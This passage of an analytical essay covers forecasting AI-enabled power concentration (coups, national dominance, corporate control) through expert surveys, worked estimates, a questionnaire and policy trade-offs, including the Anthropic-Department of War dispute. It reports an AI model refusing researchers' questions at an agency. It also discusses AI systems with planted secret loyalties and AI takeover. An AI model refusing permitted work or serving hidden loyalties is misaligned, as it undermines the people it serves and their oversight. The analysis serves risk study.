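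The 25% applies only if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. An overall estimate also requires the probability of that scenario, and one of the institute's earlier figures can easily be mistaken for it. The average expert on the panel expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. This is a prediction about colleagues' answers, and an expert could make it while thinking the scenario itself very unlikely.

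The question also counts any loss of democracy, with or without AI-enabled coups. It excludes entrenchment in China and Russia, because they already count as authoritarian, and democracies that decline only to "hybrid regime", the index's middle category.

None of these surveys gives a probability of national dominance. The closest question is about growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave advanced economies a one-in-ten chance of growing by at least 10% in 2050 under rapid progress, and emerging and developing economies the same chance of growing by at least 11%. Some respondents argued that AI would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and block the usual way for poor ones to develop. But the similar figures suggest that the panel as a whole didn't expect rich countries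 to grow much faster than poor ones. The figures can't show whether one rich country might outgrow the others, because the survey groups Japan, Germany and the United States together.

Foreign-policy experts were split on a related question in the Council on Foreign Relations survey of April to June 2026. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60 on the 0-to-100 slider, so an average would have wrongly suggested that most experts expected something in between. The "actors" could be countries or companies, and the question was about developing AI, not controlling it.

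The experts also named regulatory capture among their main concerns, and CFR describes their fear as AI laboratories gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. That is very close to corporate control, but it comes without a probability estimate.

| Survey | National dominance | Domestic takeover | Corporate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Merged with the other two and with inequality | Merged | Merged |
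| Field and colleagues | Merged with the other two | Merged | Merged |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | No question | Level of concern about authoritarian misuse | No question; inequality is a different matter |
| Forecasting Research Institute, on democracy | No question | Probability for large democracies, from any cause | No question |
| Forecasting Research Institute, on growth | Growth of groups of countries, not of one | No question | No question |
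| Brandt and Segal | Number of actors able to build the best AI | Backsliding as a concern | Regulatory capture as a concern |

The choice of respondents can change a result as much as the choice of question. In the CFR survey, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64 expected the ability to build advanced AI to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, the largest group. Without that group, the share works out at about 57%, which would have reversed the majority.

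Specialists can also be unrepresentative because their views affect which field they join. A reader commenting on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think advanced AI is very far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend a summit on existential security. A survey of people who work on power concentration would probably have a similar bias. An organiser could reduce it by including scholars of coups, competition lawyers and military planners, who chose their subjects for other reasons.

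### Two people with the same total

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that the experts consulted disagree about whether power grabs, economic forces or interference with people's understanding matters most. A combined estimate can hide this kind of disagreement.

Suppose Ana and Ben both estimate the chance of each of the three outcomes by the same date. The figures are invented, and to keep the sums simple, they assume that no two outcomes can happen together.

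| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| National dominance | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Domestic takeover | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| Corporate control | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **17%** | **17%** | **17%** |
| **Total if dominance falls to a quarter** | **15.5%** | **8%** | **11.75%** |

Ana and Ben would seem to agree to anyone who saw only their totals. Suppose they learn that new AI techniques reach other countries within weeks, even when the leading country tries to keep them secret, and both cut their estimate of dominance to a quarter of what it was. Ana's total hardly moves, while Ben's falls by more than half. They responded to the evidence in the same way, but someone who saw only the totals might conclude that Ana ignored it.

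The averages are misleading too, since neither Ana nor Ben believes that dominance has a 7% chance. Ana would do better to ask Ben how he reached 12%. If he expects the leader to stay ahead for years and she expects months, the length of the lead is their crux, the question whose answer would substantially change one of their estimates.

Medians can hide even more. Suppose a third forecaster, Carla, gives dominance 3%, takeover 3% and corporate control 11%, which also adds up to 17%. The median for each outcome is now 3%, so a report that published only the medians would suggest a total of 9%, although all three forecasters gave a total of 17%. Averages would still add up to 17%, but it is safest to publish every respondent's full set of answers, anonymously if necessary.

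### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below asks for numbers of possible futures instead of probabilities, because Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge frequencies, the sum of their estimates for the parts exceeds their estimate for the whole by less. Everyone should read the same definitions first. Then a randomly chosen half should start with question 1 and the other half with question 2, so that the organiser can see how much the order affects the answers.

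**Definitions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2050**

- *Domestic takeover:* one person or a small group, which may include a company's leaders, controls the US government for at least a year, and no court, legislature or election can remove them.
- *National dominance:* one country controls the defence and trade decisions of all the others, and no rival has a realistic prospect of ending that control.
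- *Corporate control:* either a company's leaders control the US armed forces for at least a year against the orders of the lawful government, or for five years the government enforces no restriction that one company strongly opposes, because officials believe they can't do without it.

**Questions**

1. *Combined estimate.* Imagine 1,000 futures that fit what you know today. In how many does at least one of the three events happen by the deadline?
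2. *Events.* In how many does each event happen? For national dominance, divide your number between the United States, China and any other country. For corporate control, divide it between seizure and dependence.
3. *Overlap.* In how many futures do takeover and dominance both happen? Takeover and corporate control? Dominance and corporate control? All three?
4. *Deadline.* How many of the futures in each of your answers to question 2 have already reached that event by the end of 2035?
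5. *Place.* Choose another country that you know well. In how many futures does a domestic takeover happen there? If it is already an autocracy, in how many does the same group stay in power but become much harder to remove?
6. *Conditions.* In how many of the 1,000 futures does an intelligence explosion happen by the deadline, and how many of those include each event? Which new laws or safeguards did you assume? Did you leave out futures in which AI systems take control for themselves?
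7. *Reasons against.* Write down the main ways in which all three events could fail to happen. Do you want to change any answer?
8. *Crux.* What could you learn in the next two years that would halve your largest number in question 2, or double it?

The organiser can combine each person's answers to questions 2 and 3 and compare the result with their answer to question 1. For example, a respondent might answer 120 to question 1 but give the answers from the earlier worked example to questions 2 and 3, which combine to 170. The organiser should show the respondent both numbers and ask which answers to change. Averaging them to get 145 would skip the step most likely to uncover a misunderstanding, such as forgetting to count company coups as domestic takeovers.

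A second round is worthwhile because some disagreements disappear once people realise they had read a definition differently. In the Delphi method, experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method over three rounds. If Ana still gives dominance 2% and Ben still gives it 12% after reading each other's reasons, the organiser should report both figures, along with their answers to question 8.

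## Using the estimates to choose what to do

Someone with a separate estimate for each outcome can judge how a law or company policy would change each one. This matters because many measures take power from one possible ruler and give it to another.

Government oversight of AI companies can lower the risk of a takeover by chief executives but raise the risk of one by officials, leaving the combined estimate unchanged. In an invented example, a new oversight law cuts the chance of a company takeover of the US government from 6% to 3% and raises the chance of a presidential takeover from 7% to 10%. If the two can't both happen, the total is 13% before and after. Whether the law is a good idea depends on which takeover would do more harm, and on whether a better law could lower the company risk without raising the presidential one.

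### Overseeing the companies

Oversight involves this trade-off because inspectors need a lot of access to detect a secret loyalty planted in a model. Longview Philanthropy wants to fund tools for this, such as logs of training data and an independent registry of hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the model. But Longview warns that a government could misuse these tools to control how companies train their models. For example, an official who decides which models to register could hold up a model until its maker changed it to speak more favorably of the president.

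80,000 Hours worries less about transparency rules and audits because it thinks power-seekers would find them harder to misuse than a detailed account of how a takeover might work. That is probably right if many people see the results, but less likely if one ministry runs the registry, so a forecaster should ask who would receive the information. When a capability is too dangerous to share widely, 80,000 Hours suggests that companies share it with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. If that held the presidential risk to 8% in the example while the company risk still fell to 3%, the combined estimate would fall to 11%.

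Campaigns for new safeguards can also backfire. 80,000 Hours worries that they might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or start a scramble in which everyone tries to seize it before somebody else does. That would raise the risk from both presidents and companies.

### One national project or several

Some people want the US government to run one large project to build the most powerful AI. Filan suggested to Davidson that this would raise the risk of a coup, because it would bring AI, military and executive power together. Davidson partly disagreed, because he thinks existing protections are so poor that a single project designed to prevent a coup could make one less likely than it is now. Very little constrains the companies, and no explicit checks stop a president from demanding AI without guardrails for use throughout the government and military. He said that if there are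 only a few companies, they might be in quite a weak position to negotiate.

He thinks it would probably be best to have several projects, with the government regulating each one and requiring transparency and safety measures. He told Filan that separately trained systems could then check each other for secret loyalties.

The case for a single project therefore depends on its design, and Davidson says somebody still has to work out the details. A government might start a project before that happens. Longview warns that sudden economic upheaval could cause countries to nationalise AI development, which it considers a significant risk in itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a takeover is 10% under present arrangements, 7% with a carefully designed project and 20% with a careless one. Creating the project lowers the risk only if the chance of a careful design is above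 about 77%, because 0.77 × 7% + 0.23 × 20% = 10%.

Davidson expects competition between American companies to keep AI affordable for foreigners. A single project would also end that competition, so a forecaster should raise the estimate of national dominance. The effect on corporate control depends on who runs the project. In the Apex story, the company gained its hold over the government after officials put all American AI development under one council.

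The best argument for a single project is that it could lower the risk of AI takeover. As 80,000 Hours points out, a sole developer wouldn't have competitors pushing it to skimp on safety. Davidson thinks most measures against coups also help against misaligned AI, and that the real conflict between the two aims is over the number of projects. Someone who thinks AI takeover is much more likely than any human takeover could accept everything he says about coups and still prefer one project.

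### Selling AI to autocracies and building data centres in democracies

Filan asked Davidson whether AI companies could simply refuse to sell to the countries most at risk of an AI-enabled coup. Davidson doubted that this would be a very aggressive step, since governments probably wouldn't want their adversaries to have the most powerful systems anyway. He thought selling versions with guardrails against centralising power would be very complicated, because running a surveillance state involves many narrowly defined tasks, and a guardrail would have to detect their combined purpose. Filan added that buyers might suspect the seller of tampering with the systems in other ways too.

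Davidson fears that refusing only delays the problem until China can supply other autocracies. If so, how much refusing changes a forecast depends on the forecast's deadline. A five-year delay could greatly reduce the chance of a takeover by 2035 but barely change the chance of one by 2060. The delay might still be useful if it gave a leader's domestic rivals time to act.

Refusing to sell would also make Chinese dominance less likely but American dominance more likely, because a country has to keep its technology at home to outgrow the rest of the world.

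Longview wants allied democracies to build much more computing capacity, to spread it among several countries and to keep democracies as a group well ahead of authoritarian rivals. An American ruler who had seized power at home would then face allied countries that could run advanced AI themselves.

But a country doesn't necessarily control the data centres on its territory. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. If those three companies built most of the new data centres in Germany and Japan, the German and Japanese governments could seize the buildings but might struggle to keep them running or replace the chips. The new capacity would do less to prevent American dominance than Longview hopes, and might make both governments more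 dependent on American companies. A forecaster should therefore count only the capacity that a host country could keep running after a dispute with its suppliers.

### When a company refuses its government

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US military brought the question of company refusals to court. The Defense Department, since restyled the Department of War, first used Anthropic's AI model Claude to support military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

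According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal ruling, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept the language by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these orders and calls the record "slim" in discussing the evidence the government had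 submitted to justify them.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). But on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

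Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the two rulings can coexist. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", so in Washington the department didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

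The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. The California ruling still stands. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and Foretek (2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

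Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for the risks of power concentration, but they don't say which side they have in mind.

Someone who mainly fears a president taking too much power will see Anthropic's refusal as a check on the executive. The company refused to help with force that doesn't depend on soldiers and with surveillance of citizens, both of which would be especially useful to a would-be autocrat. A promise to stick to lawful uses might not prevent either. Davidson thinks, for example, that current American law may permit robot soldiers that obey whatever the president orders. By refusing, a company helps restrain the president, as soldiers and officials have done until now.

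The punishment also went well beyond the loss of a contract. The department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but instead invoked a rarely used security law, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Anthropic argues that the appeal ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

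Someone who mainly fears companies can look at the same facts and see unelected executives deciding which lawful operations the government may carry out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a technology the military depends on. The department had some evidence that this could cause trouble. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would violate its terms. Anthropic's good intentions don't fully answer this objection, since another company could use the same power for worse ends.

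Both readings are reasonable, and the better one depends partly on whether the government can switch to another supplier. If it can, a refusal costs it time and money, but if it can't, the company has a veto over the state, which is close to corporate control. In this case the government dropped the company instead of giving way, which is evidence against dependence. But the military still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

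It also matters whether the company is open about its limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeal, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as grounds for a blacklist, ABC News reports. Davidson makes a similar distinction for employees of AI companies. He supports whistleblowing but would be nervous about employees secretly changing a model to prevent a coup, because that is so similar to planting a secret loyalty. Longview would like companies to work out "red lines" for what they supply to governments, with publicly visible triggers.

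The dispute should slightly lower forecasters' estimate of the chance that a company makes the US government dependent on it, because officials were willing to exclude a leading supplier. It should slightly raise their estimate of the chance that a president gets AI that puts his or her orders above the law, because the appeal ruling makes refusal more expensive and the remaining suppliers may be more compliant. A reversal by the full court would be a reason to undo much of that increase.

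### The five measures side by side

The table gives the likely direction of each effect. These are judgements based on the arguments above, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Measure | National dominance | Domestic takeover | Corporate control | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight of AI companies | Little change | Higher if only the executive does the overseeing | Lower, because plots are harder to hide | Would officials use their access to shape the models? |
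| One national AI project instead of several regulated ones | Higher, because a single seller can overcharge or refuse foreigners | Higher, because a few officials could control the best AI | Lower if officials run it, higher if one company does | Would a government in a hurry design it well? |
| Refusing to sell advanced AI to autocracies | Lower for China, higher for the United States | Lower in those autocracies for some years | Little change | How soon could China supply them? |
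| Building compute across democracies | Lower, because allies can run their own AI | Little change in the United States; perhaps slightly higher in host countries, whose leaders gain capacity | Higher in host countries if American firms own the data centres | Could the host keep them running alone? |
| Letting companies refuse government uses | Little change | Lower, if no equally capable company agrees instead | Higher, if the government has no other supplier | Will the courts protect companies that refuse? |

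### Who loses, how many people, and for how long

A forecaster who knew all these effects exactly would still have to compare the harms. A takeover of the United States would take political power from about 340 million people. Under American dominance, Americans would keep their votes, but the other 96% of the world's population would lose their say over defence and trade. If one company gained control of a government, that country's citizens and officials would lose power, and so would people in any other country that relied on the company.

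The loss also depends on what people had before. Davidson thinks a coup in the United States would be "very, very bad" because it would destroy a working system of checks and balances. Coups have mostly happened in countries with worse government, so they have often destroyed less, though many were still extremely bad. In the worst cases, unchecked rulers have done enormous harm within one country. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

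Longview lists three ways authoritarian rule has ended: leaders grow old and die, foreign powers intervene, or citizens rebel. AI could make all three less likely. AI systems could keep following a dead ruler's wishes, and citizens would struggle to defeat an army of obedient machines. A domestic takeover followed by national dominance would probably last longest, because no foreign power would be left to intervene. Dependence on a company may be the easiest to reverse, as long as the government can still send in the police.

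80,000 Hours considers some arguments for optimism about the very long run but doesn't find them particularly compelling. One is that rulers with enormous wealth might let everybody live comfortably. Another is that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents.

Differences in duration can settle the trade-off in the oversight example, where the combined estimate stayed at 13%. Suppose a president's unchecked rule would last 30 years on average and a company's 10. The law would then raise the expected number of years under unchecked rule from 0.06 × 10 + 0.07 × 30 = 2.7 to 0.03 × 10 + 0.10 × 30 = 3.3, so it would do harm. If the company's rule would last 30 years and the president's 10, the law would lower the expected number from 2.5 to 1.9, so it would be a good idea.

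Davidson described two ways to weigh these harms when Filan asked how worrying an AI-enabled coup in an already autocratic country would be. On what he called the "hard-nosed, longtermist" view, the important question is who will control the resources of space over the very long term. A dictator in a weak country would matter much less, because they would be unlikely to get a sizeable share of those resources. Davidson expects the United States to take them for itself or divide them with China. On the humanitarian view, a coup is awful for the people living under it wherever it happens.

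The choice of view can reverse priorities. Suppose, with invented figures, that twenty small countries with 10 million people each have a 30% chance of a takeover, and the United States has a 5% chance. The expected number of people who lose their political power is 60 million in the small countries and 17 million in the United States, so the humanitarian view puts the small countries first. Now suppose that an American dictator would end up controlling half of everything humanity ever does in space, and the small countries' dictators would control none of it. The expected loss from the American risk is then 2.5% of the long-term future, and the expected loss from the others is almost zero, so the United States comes first.

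The two views also differ on the value of delay. If refusing to sell AI to an autocracy postpones a takeover by five years, its people keep whatever freedom they have for five more years. On the humanitarian view, that is valuable even if the takeover still happens. On the long-term view, the delay matters only if it changes who ends up in control. Someone who holds this view should care more about how the United States organises and oversees its own AI projects.

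The ranking of national dominance also depends on which view one takes. On the long-term view, a democratic United States that dominated the world would be far less worrying than a dictator who did, because several hundred million people would share the decisions. A foreigner who takes the humanitarian view would care more about how the dominant country treated everyone else, and American voters could treat foreigners badly even without a dictator.

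Entrenchment in China is serious on both views, since it would affect 1.4 billion people in a country strong enough to claim a large share of space. But seriousness alone doesn't make it the first priority. Longview plans to focus on democracies because changing how authoritarian governments use AI seems much harder, though it is open to proposals. Halving a 5% risk does more good than cutting a 40% risk by one percentage point, unless the second harm is at least two and a half times as bad.
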